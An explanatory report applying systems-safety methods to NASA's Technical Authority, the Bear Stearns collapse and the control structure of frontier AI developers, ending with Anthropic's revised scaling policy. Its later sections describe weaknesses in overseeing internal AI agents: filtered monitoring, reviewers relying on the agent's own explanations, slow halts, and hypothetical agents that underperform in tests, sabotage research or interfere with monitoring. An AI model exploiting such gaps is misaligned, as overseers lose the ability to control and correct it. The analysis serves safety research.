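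Under the new plan, engineers called technical warrant holders would approve the requirements for each system and any changes to them. The warrant holders would have their own budget and line of management. Other engineers, called trusted agents, would assist them while continuing to work on the projects.

NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked the MIT group to analyse what could go wrong with this plan. The steps appear in a later report by Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*. The hazard was "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident (loss)", and the group derived four requirements from it:

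- Safety comes first in technical decisions, and the people who make these decisions are independent of cost and schedule.
- Highly qualified experts make the decisions, with broad participation by the workforce.
- Good safety analyses are available from the earliest design work onwards, and engineers and managers use them.
- Staff have channels for raising technical concerns, and the agency has a process for settling the conflicts that follow.

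This hazard is much vaguer than one in a factory. An inspector can swab a packing line for *Listeria*, but no comparable test can identify a poor decision before something goes wrong.

The group then wrote down the safety duties of every office in the plan and matched the requirements to them. It found some omissions, and some overlapping duties that could lead to conflict. Next it adapted the four kinds of unsafe control action into four types of risk:

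1. The Authority makes or approves an unsafe decision.
2. It forbids a safe one. Such caution would hamper NASA's missions and, over time, cost the Authority its support.
3. It decides too slowly, which reduces its influence and also costs it support.
4. It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and operates its spacecraft.

The group applied each type to each duty. For example, the chief engineer's duty to maintain technical standards could go wrong if nobody writes the standards, if they are inadequate, if they weaken under outside pressure, or if nobody updates them when conditions change. Doing this for the whole structure produced about 250 risks, most of which seemed too important to dismiss.

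To shorten the list, the group first sorted the risks into immediate and substantial concerns, longer-term concerns, and matters that NASA's standard processes could handle. It then turned to the simulation model, where about three-quarters of the risks corresponded to variables. The group varied the model's settings and rated each of these variables low, medium or high according to how much it changed. The remaining quarter of the risks had no counterpart in the model and could not be rated this way.

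### Two simulated outcomes, and what NASA did

The group ran the model 200 times, randomly varying its assumptions about the Authority by up to 30 per cent either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the Authority quickly became effective and credible, declined somewhat as success led to complacency, and then settled at a level that kept risk low for a long time. In the other runs, its effectiveness and credibility rose fast and then collapsed because it had too little money, support or power over operational decisions. Accidents became frequent. NASA then spent more on safety, but the warrant holders no longer had the credibility to make use of it. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers, which allow a flight to go ahead although it does not meet a requirement.

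The three-quarters figure is the share of good outcomes within a range that the group chose around its own estimates, not the probability that the Authority would have worked. Each run lasts 1,000 months, or about 83 years, far longer than any shuttle programme. If the model's feedback loops are right, the runs show that fairly modest changes in resources and power could determine whether a safety body lasts or collapses.

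The group also used the runs to find out which warning signs come early. Waivers were a late sign, because they piled up only when risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation was a better one, since it rose together with risk. The runs also showed how a growing number of incidents could make the Authority fail. Staff at first respond by working faster, but beyond a certain load they cut corners, so repairs become less effective and the backlog grows. However, warrant holders can count only the incidents they hear about. Dulac and colleagues therefore also suggested watching whether the Authority could still recruit the best engineers, because people inside an organisation know which posts carry influence. They noted that these signs still needed testing at the real agency.

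The most specific finding was that the plan protected warrant holders from project budgets and schedules but left the trusted agents exposed to both. In the model, the Authority's performance depended heavily on the quality of the safety analyses it received, and employees outside the Authority produced those analyses. The Authority could therefore make its decisions independently and still rely on the projects for its information.

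NASA was already changing the Authority's design. Dulac and colleagues warned in their 2007 report that the models followed a plan from March 2005 and needed updating. A chart the group drew in 2006, after talks with the official in charge of introducing the Authority, still shows a flow of technical authority. It includes chief engineers for programmes and projects and lead engineers at the field centres, but no warrant holders. NASA seems to have kept the function and moved it into its regular engineering organisation. If so, the Authority did not last long enough in its planned form to show which simulated pattern was more accurate.

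The group reused the method for the NASA office developing the next generation of spacecraft, this time after interviewing 44 employees. In that model, enforcing the schedule aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent and seriously damaged safety. Giving safety work higher priority lowered costs because engineers had fewer designs to redo. These results also come from a model, and nobody could compare them with a finished spacecraft.

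### Bear Stearns as an engineering accident

Bear Stearns was one of the five big American investment banks. On Thursday 13 March 2008 it told its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it could not operate normally the next day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $12.9 billion, and that Sunday JP Morgan agreed to buy it for $2 a share, a price the two firms later raised to $10. Bear Stearns executives told an official inquiry that the collapse was like an act of God. This explanation alarmed Spencer (2012), whose master's thesis *Engineering Financial Safety*, supervised by Leveson, used CAST to analyse the collapse as if it were an engineering accident.

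Spencer named four hazards: the bank cannot pay its debts as they fall due, its liabilities exceed its assets, the market cannot value a financial instrument, or the market cannot tell whether the bank is creditworthy. The first two can occur separately, just as a homeowner can miss a mortgage payment even though the house has gained value.

CAST puts a physical process at the bottom of the control structure. Spencer used the balance sheet instead, with the accounting rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity, the owners' stake. This rule cannot serve as a safety constraint, because equity is defined as assets minus liabilities, so the rule holds for every firm, solvent or not. A firm is insolvent on its balance sheet when equity falls below zero. The quantities that matter to a controller are therefore equity and available cash.

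The constraints were also harder to define than in engineering. Everyone agrees that aircraft must stay apart, but a bank that could repay all its debts at all times would, in Spencer's view, make no profit. She settled for requiring that a bank can pay its debts as they come due, and left aside whether a market that lets people maximise personal profit can be safe.

She grouped the controllers into three sets.

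| Controllers | What they could do | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns executives and traders | Borrow, trade, reduce debt, set pay | House prices could not fall, and lenders would always accept certain assets as security |
| Other firms in the market | Lend, trade, or decline to do either | They understood what they were buying, and conditions would not change suddenly |
| SEC, Federal Reserve and Treasury | Set and enforce rules, lend in an emergency | Banks would regulate themselves, and one failure would not endanger the whole system |

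By late 2007 Bear Stearns relied on repos for its short-term funding. In a repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day, at a slightly higher price. The firm therefore needed willing lenders every day.

Spencer's timeline shows what the controllers knew. On 30 January Bear Stearns's treasurer reported that an accounting error had led the firm to overstate its available funds by $5 billion. The SEC demanded daily reports, and on 3 March it inspected the funds and found "no significant issues". On 10 March the firm still had $18 billion, which seemed enough. That day the rating agency Moody's downgraded 15 mortgage securities that Bear Stearns had issued, and investors began to panic. On 11 March Goldman Sachs declined a routine $5 million transaction, though it agreed the next day at a higher fee. The media reported the refusal, and Bear Stearns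 had to pay out $1.1 billion to counterparties who wanted more security. It collapsed a day later.

In STAMP terms, the SEC seems to have had frequent feedback about the wrong quantity, though Spencer does not say so. It knew how much money Bear Stearns had, but the firm's collapse depended on whether others would keep lending to it. The Federal Reserve's control action was mistimed, because the lending to investment banks that it announced on 11 March would not start until the end of the month.

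Her main finding is that Bear Stearns depended on the market both to change its balance sheet and to learn about its own condition. Every change needed a willing partner outside the firm, so its executives had less control than they thought. The firm judged its condition from prices and lenders' behaviour. When lenders noticed trouble they stopped lending, so the firm lost its means of acting just as it received the warning.

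The control structure also helps explain why traders took large risks. They could claim credit for gains immediately, but news of losses had to pass from shareholders through the executive committee, the chief executive and the business unit before it reached the traders responsible.

Spencer makes five recommendations:

- The financial sector should have a single body to oversee its regulation.
- This body should study how parts of the system depend on one another and adapt its rules as the system changes.
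- Firms should regularly examine their own control structures for weak controls and missing feedback.
- Pay should reflect losses as well as gains, and if that proves impossible, regulators should limit pay across the sector.
- Regulators should look at the mix of short-term and long-term funding, and firms should have a plan for losing any one source.

The last recommendation follows closely from the events of March 2008. The case for a single regulator is weaker. Spencer points to loopholes and coordination problems among the agencies, but she analysed them as one group because she knew too little about how they worked together. Her analysis therefore cannot show whether divided supervision made this collapse more likely.

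### A firm with no physical process

The parts of CAST that deal with beliefs and feedback worked well on a bank, giving a clear account of why intelligent people kept doing what they did, without making anyone a villain. The controlled process at the bottom of the structure was harder to model. A sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it is failing, whereas, as Spencer observes, a dam stays whole however many people believe it has a crack. STAMP separates the process from the controllers' models of it, but here the lenders' beliefs were part of the process.

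Spencer dealt with this by treating the market as a controller, which she admits is a major simplification, and she left open how analysts should handle a component that both senses and acts. The simplification also creates a practical problem, because CAST assigns each controller responsibilities, and thousands of separate traders cannot jointly accept one or carry out a recommendation. Spencer had no inside knowledge of Bear Stearns and relied largely on published accounts. She treated the firm mostly as one unit and assumed nobody had committed fraud. She thought an analyst who worked in the industry would do better.

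### Compared with the official inquiries

Both cases also had a conventional inquiry, and the STAMP analyses added fairly little about the causes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had already described the effects of past success, budget pressure, contracting and weak independence. It had also warned against investigations that stop at the broken part and the person nearest to it.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the collapse of Bear Stearns on risky mortgage assets, short-term funding and high debt, and attributed these to poor management, a pay system that encouraged borrowing, and inadequate supervision by the SEC. Spencer acknowledges that commentators had already made most of the good points about the collapse. Her analysis adds the market's double role and the unequal ways gains and losses reached employees. She also claims that CAST is more objective than the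 commission's narrative, but she had to choose which regulators to treat as one, what to count as a controller and which features of the market to accept as given. Leveson's complaint that investigators choose the links in a chain of events applies to these choices too.

The NASA work contributed most through its analysis of the proposed remedy, rather than of the accident. Before NASA had much experience with the Authority, the MIT group looked for ways it could fail and found the exposed trusted agents, the overload of investigations and the warning signs that come too late. Spencer did not examine her own proposals in this way, although a single financial regulator could also approve something unsafe, forbid something useful, act too slowly, or make good decisions that banks find ways around.

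## The control structure of a frontier AI company, mapped from public documents

The MIT group worked from NASA's plan for the Technical Authority and could talk to NASA staff. Outsiders analysing a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly have to rely on what the company publishes and what the law makes it disclose. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tested how much can be learned from that material. They studied internal deployment, in which a company's staff use an AI system, in this case an agent that writes and changes software. Such an agent can alter the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt these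 changes in time to prevent serious harm.

### An operating concept for a generic developer

AI companies do not publish the kind of operating concept that STECA analyses, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer. They combined three kinds of source: the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie capability levels to safeguards; the system cards and risk reports that companies issue about particular models; and enacted law, chiefly California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice. They left out proposed laws, which are not yet binding.

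They then analysed the concept in two passes. In the first, they built a control structure from these official sources alone. They labelled each element as stated in the sources, implied by them (an order to stop something implies some way of knowing that it needs stopping), or missing from them but necessary for the structure to make sense. From this structure, they derived requirements that a coherent developer would have to meet.

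The second pass compared the requirements with different evidence, including research on how AI companies operate, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each as evidenced, violated or unknown. Carlucci and colleagues treat every "unknown" as something the developer ought to disclose, because the published concept depends on the requirement and no outsider can check it.

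They did not count it as a gap when the public documents omitted a practice that every software company follows. They assumed that the imaginary developer follows it too, and asked who configures it and who audits it.

### The map, level by level

The resulting model has fifteen controllers. Five are AI systems that screen, monitor or review the agent's work, four are security mechanisms such as access control, and six are human roles, from code reviewers up to an executive-level safety officer. The operating concept mentions board-level oversight, but the model omits boards, outside auditors, legislatures and courts, and includes the regulator only as the recipient of incident reports. The table condenses the lower levels and adds the missing ones from company documents, California law and the usual powers of such bodies. Its last column is an inference from the feedback each controller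 gets, not a finding of Carlucci and colleagues.

| Level | Control actions | Feedback | Likely process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Write code, run commands | Instructions, results of its commands and tests | The task is what the instructions describe |
| Engineers | Assign tasks, change the agent's permissions, stop it, approve its code | The code, the agent's explanation, comments from an AI reviewer | The explanation matches the code |
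| Safety team | Investigate alerts, stop an agent, replace its output with a more trusted model's | Cases that automated monitors select and summarise | The selection includes the serious cases |
| Executives | Decide on scaling, safeguards and deployment | Test results, advice from internal safety bodies | The model has reached a particular capability level |
| Board | Question, appoint and remove executives | Reports from executives and committees | Executives are following the safety framework |
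| Outside auditors and evaluators | Publish findings, criticise a company's risk assessment | The documents and model access that the company grants | What they saw is representative |
| Regulators | Demand reports, seek penalties | Incident reports, risk summaries, whistleblowers | The company does what it describes |
| Legislature and courts | Pass laws, fund regulators, decide cases | Hearings, regulators' reports, lawsuits, accidents | Existing law covers the danger |

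The agent is both a controlled process and a controller, since engineers direct it and it changes the code. Engineers reviewing a change receive the agent's explanation together with the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer will tend to confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. Part of the engineer's process model therefore comes from the system the engineer is meant to control.

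The safety team sees only a small part of the agents' work directly. Automated monitors read records of the agents' sessions, and a second automated stage discards most of what the first one flags. According to company reports that Carlucci and colleagues cite, about thirty summaries a week reached human reviewers at Anthropic, while OpenAI counted about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months. Carlucci and colleagues consider it a hazard if critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated filtering. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

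Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The FDA's safety office had a similar advisory role in the Vioxx case. The leadership's decisions depend heavily on two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. If the leadership misjudges which threshold a model has reached, it will probably choose the wrong safeguards.

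Outside reviewers have less authority. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims, but is not obliged, to have credible, independent outside parties review its Risk Reports, which it publishes with some redactions. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw has to persuade an executive, a director or a regulator to act on it.

According to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, the bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, confidentially disclose summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and protect whistleblowers. Developers that break the commitments in their own frameworks face monetary penalties. Carlucci and colleagues add that an imminent threat shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Unlike the companies in Leveson's generic hierarchy, a developer under SB 53 writes much of the standard that the state enforces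 against it.

Companies now write separate documents for these legal duties. OpenAI (2026) announced one in May for California and EU law, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will also keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator who reads only the legal document may miss some of the controls the company relies on.

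### Roughly fifty gaps

The first pass produced a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points where the published description was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources describe the controls around the agent fairly fully, including access controls, monitoring and code review. The gaps there mostly concern quantities, such as whether people can review changes as fast as agents make them. The sources give much less detail about who sets policy and how controllers coordinate.

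The sources do not identify who is responsible for four control actions: deciding what the agent may access over time, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries for the state, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The law requires the summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to learn at least which office handles them.

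For other policies, the sources identify an enforcer but no one assigned to keep the policy current. These include the list of permitted commands against which a mechanism checks each command the agent issues, access control, the automated tests on security-relevant code, and the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent runs. Engineers review changes one at a time, so a long series of small, sensible exceptions could loosen a policy without anyone noticing.

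Carlucci and colleagues studied this problem further using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a bad outcome even when nothing has failed. In their model, one set of policies shapes how developers work, what the agent may do, how reviewers check code and when monitors raise an alert. If these policies drift, all four controls weaken together. A new model causes the same problem suddenly, because the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Shell's Moerdijk plant had a similar problem when its catalyst changed.

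According to the table, the safety officer may "authorise or restrict" capability levels, training and the scope of deployment. The executive-level safety team may also authorise temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but the sources do not name anyone with the authority to pull back a model that staff are already using.

Five of the table's 21 rows have no stated feedback channel, and all five are about governance: access policy, risk assessment, scaling decisions, early deployment and pausing. Carlucci and colleagues do not list this among their main patterns. Public documents describe how a company monitors its agents much better than they describe how its leaders would learn that one of their own decisions had gone wrong. Some of the blanks may come from merging several companies into one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, reviews safeguards and reports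 to the leadership, which looks like a feedback channel for at least some of these decisions.

### What a gap in the record can prove

A company may have assigned all of these duties without saying so publicly, so Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that the controllers missing from public documents are missing in practice. They ask developers either to disclose the missing element or to explain why the structure works without it, and they would let a designated auditor see sensitive operational data in confidence.

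According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), when the company's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has therefore now named who can pause work for this kind of alert. It also reported that it had stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Someone at the company evidently had authority to scale back its work, but OpenAI does not identify in the post who made the decision.

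OpenAI's May framework fills part of another gap by assigning legal responsibility for compliance and providing for some upkeep. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC for California. Blockport also reports that the company reassesses the framework at least once a year, and that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who may propose changes. These provisions do not settle who maintains the list of permitted commands. Carlucci and colleagues used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, but Anthropic brought version 3.3 into force on 26 May.

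Information missing from a public record can also be missing from the internal documents behind it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses. One entry covered Avola, software that applies written legal rules to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. It recorded only that the city had assessed the risks to fundamental rights and data protection. The city let the researchers read the full fundamental-rights assessment, in which it had answered a question about how it measured errors by saying the problem was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The contractor that built Avola may still have measured errors without the city recording the results.

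### Four ways to get a halt wrong

Halting an internal deployment is one control action on the map. Carlucci and colleagues analysed the decision by engineers or the safety team to stop one running agent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a security team's decision to shut down a whole deployment in a scenario where a research agent might leak the company's secret code.

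Carlucci and colleagues suggest that a halt may never come because each controller assumes another is dealing with the problem, or because people have stopped reacting after many harmless alerts. OpenAI pages three teams, and the activity stops if nobody can clear the alert. That is an advantage here, but it would still be useful to know which team gives the order. A controller may also see that a halt is necessary and decline to order it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) attributes such reluctance to dependence on the AI. The company may need the revenue, critical services may have come to rely on the system, powerful backers may resist, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project.

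The agent may also have been working normally, in which case the halt wastes research time and can leave a change to the company's systems half finished. False alarms also make colleagues less willing to order or obey the next halt. The MIT group expected a similar effect from an overcautious Technical Authority at NASA.

A halt can also come too late. Carlucci and colleagues attribute this to slow feedback and to slow procedures, where the controller knows what to do but has to wait for permission. By the time the order arrives, automated systems may already have built the harmful code into other products. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require that a company detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out, or else slow the agent down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the 30 minutes allowed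 for clearing the alert are additional, an agent could work for an hour before anyone had to stop it.

Finally, a halt can last too long or end too soon. Carlucci and colleagues left this cell of their table blank for stopping an agent. Mylius filled it with a security team that keeps the deployment shut after it has investigated and fixed the problem. Neither lists a halt that ends too early, which is probably more dangerous because the cause may still be there. However, one of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints, which applies after losses have occurred, forbids the company to restart the model until it has validated its safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown. None of their 21 rows covers who decides that a halt may end. That person will be under pressure from everyone whose work has stopped, so it matters who they are and whom they answer to.

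### When the controlled system can influence its controllers

Two other maps cover different parts of the hierarchy. Barrett and colleagues study a single loop, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI system. They exclude management and regulators, except to note that these higher levels influence which safety constraints the controller adopts. This narrower scope lets them examine the controller's process model closely. For example, a company may underestimate an AI model that performs below its ability in testing, and then deploy it with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Managers may also take a period without accidents as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary, as they did in the NASA simulation.

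Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA can handle a controller less capable than what it controls, and compare this with a chief executive who directs an organisation of thousands. They concede that an AI system might differ from a human organisation in its speed and the scale on which it could deceive. If an advanced AI turned out to be uncontrollable, no working control structure could be drawn for it. They think trying to draw one might still be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system.

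"Engineering a Safer World", an essay on Leveson's book of the same name, maps the whole hierarchy in a few boxes. An AI agent is at the bottom, with research and development on one side and deployment and monitoring on the other. Above them is company leadership, and above that is society, including regulators, courts, insurers and the public. The essayist, who modelled risks of this kind at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, argues that AI differs from other controlled technologies because it can in principle influence any level of the hierarchy, either because someone directs it to or because its own aims are misaligned. Within the company, an AI agent might sabotage research or interfere with monitoring. Higher up, AI systems might affect legislation through lobbying or propaganda.

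One of the essay's examples requires no hostile intent. As AI takes over more research, fewer people take part in it, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers, but this helps less if staff don't see most of the work. Carlucci and colleagues describe a comparable process in ordinary software work. Code written by the agent enters the company's codebase, tests and documentation, which later reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias gradually becomes part of the standard for judging its code.

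Controlled parties have always influenced their controllers to some extent, as drug companies did with doctors and the FDA. The essay argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do this at every level at once, which would turn a safety problem into a security problem with the AI as the opponent. This is an argument about what could happen, and the essay does not estimate how likely any of these routes is. Carlucci and colleagues also note that one of their three methods assumes people and systems are doing their best, so it could not represent an agent that deliberately worked around its controls.

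### Different analysts, different maps

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements visible without removing them. The analyses in this small literature differ widely, even though the people involved overlap. Fillingham worked on both the Carlucci and the Barrett papers, and Mylius commented on the Carlucci paper. Mylius treats the company as the system but includes no executives or board, and concentrates on stolen intellectual property. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, published on a personal website, lists fourteen kinds of controller, from the "global polity" down to information regulators. It treats all the frontier laboratories as one controller, so it could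 not show a gap in a safety officer's authority.

Carlucci and colleagues' paper contains some of this variation. Their STECA model has fifteen controllers, while their STPA model has three: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. STECA found no named owner for policy upkeep, but their analysis of ordinary work assigns it to the "safety team, leadership, platform/security". Most readers would find that assignment reasonable, so an analyst can close a gap this way without noticing it. One language model drafted about 250 candidate loss scenarios for the STPA, and another sorted them into 35 types. The researchers reviewed the output and warn that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

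De Troya and colleagues' workshops on the Dutch welfare software give more direct evidence. Six people received the same draft map, worked on it alone for 40 minutes and then discussed it with their group. The two city staff added political bodies, from the aldermen who commission the software up to the national parliament. Two people from civil society organisations added routes for complaints and questioned who had carried out the risk assessments. Two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, added the least, mainly support organisations and counsellors. One of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

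The numbers are small, and everyone started from the same draft, which probably made the maps more alike. Even so, each person's additions closely reflected their job. De Troya and colleagues merged the six sheets into one map, and the contributions helped them identify hazards that the register alone would not have shown, including the difficulty of contesting a wrong decision.

The starting list of losses also depends on whose point of view the analysis takes. Carlucci and colleagues took the developer's, so their six losses are intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over the company's own code and infrastructure. Harm to people outside the company is included mainly as a liability. They chose this boundary to keep the analysis manageable, and they acknowledge that society is a higher-level stakeholder with losses of its own.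 A regulator who started from society's losses would need a map that showed the levels above the safety officer in at least as much detail as the levels below.

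## Drift under competition: how AI companies' safety commitments changed

A control structure based on company documents shows the controls as of one date, but companies keep revising those documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Some revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it. In February 2026 the company removed a pledge to stop training when its safeguards were not ready. Leveson took the idea of drift from Jens Rasmussen, whose original account helps in judging whether these changes count as drift.

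### Why organisations move towards accidents

Rasmussen's (1997) *Risk management in a dynamic society* describes the control of hazards as a hierarchy that runs from governments, which weigh safety against employment and trade, down to the staff who act on the hazardous process. Leveson's diagram of a regulated industry has much the same shape. Rasmussen also listed public opinion, market conditions, the education of staff and new technology as outside pressures on this hierarchy. He complained that a different academic discipline studies each level, so few people study how the levels affect one another.

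People in such a system have a lot of freedom in how they do their work, within three boundaries. The company fails economically beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for the easiest way to work, and both pressures move work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Rasmussen compared people's constant small experiments with how they work to the random motion of gas molecules. Under steady pressure, these random steps add up to movement in one direction.

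Each step looks sensible because hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so skipping one usually has no visible effect. Whether skipping it is safe depends on what people elsewhere have done to their own layers, which is hard to see from inside one department. Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that sailed from Zeebrugge with its doors open. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had already made the ship less stable. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth led to a change in the docking procedure, and were pressing the crew for time. Each decision made sense to the department that made it. Rasmussen concluded, as Leveson did about Bhopal, that something else would probably have triggered the accident later.

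Leveson's doctoral student Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributed the same drift to differences in timing. Organisations measure performance over the short term, but they observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. Marais found the same patterns of decline in industries that share little technology, including eroding safety, complacency, safety programmes that fall short of expectations, and safety practices that stay the same while the technology advances. She also developed versions for NASA, including one about contracting out work and one about short-term savings. She thought managers would see much less conflict between performance and safety if they considered a longer period.

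Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but only while they continue. He had more hope for making the boundary explicit so that people can learn to work near it. AI developers' capability thresholds are an attempt at this, although the companies did not take the idea from Rasmussen.

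### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic described its public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. One threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. If a model reached it before the required safeguards were ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

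A footnote to the pledge allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic broadened this exception into a general principle. It now separates its plans as a company from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

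| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay | A model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or strong evidence that all such rivals have contained the risk when it has not |
| If the evidence is unclear | Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |
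| What ends the delay | The safeguards meet the standard | Anthropic makes a strong case that it has contained the risk, loses its lead, or matches its rivals' safety |
| What the board does | Receives the executives' decision before the company proceeds | Must approve the risk assessment if the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |

The second row may matter most in practice. Uncertainty about a model led to stricter safeguards under the old policy, whereas uncertainty about competitors removes the promise to delay under the new one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The control in the last row became stronger, since the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, can now block a decision of this kind.

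Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

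Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and some of the safeguards that more capable models would need were probably beyond any single company. For example, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had judged the highest standard of security for model weights currently impossible. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish.

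In Rasmussen's terms, Anthropic tried to make the boundary of safe operation visible and found that it could not measure where that boundary was. Rasmussen also described similar weakness at other levels of the hierarchy. In his map of tanker and ferry accidents, a depressed shipping market in the 1980s led to competition that neutralised the insurers and national administrations meant to uphold standards. Applying his model to AI companies is an interpretation, but Anthropic's account of competitive pressure and slow government action fits it closely.

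The change affected promises about future models more than existing practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Drift, as Rasmussen described it, is a change in how people work, and a written policy is only indirect evidence of that. He also noted that people rarely follow rules to the letter. If Anthropic had kept a pledge it did not expect to honour, outsiders would have had a more reassuring document but a less accurate picture of the company's intentions.

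The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety pledge worthless. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what such pledges had meant. One pointed to an early description of them that mentioned escape clauses and presented government policy as the goal. Another replied that a promise to delay if needed would be odd if it lapsed whenever others did not delay. The footnote in the old policy supports the first commenter's reading of Anthropic's own pledge, but most readers would have taken the prominent pledge as the rule and the footnote as an unlikely exception.

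### The smaller revisions

Drift consists of many small changes, so a single large one does not show it. Anthropic publishes a log of revisions to its safety commitments and gives a reason for most of them. The table lists some of the smaller revisions. Sorting them into looser and stricter is an interpretation, and Anthropic would probably dispute some of the labels.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
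|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments come at least every six months instead of every three. Early signs that a model can copy itself and survive on its own lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and internal critique of risk assessments |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Adds a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
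| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers theft by insiders with privileged access | |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | | Anthropic may pause in situations the policy does not list. The Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

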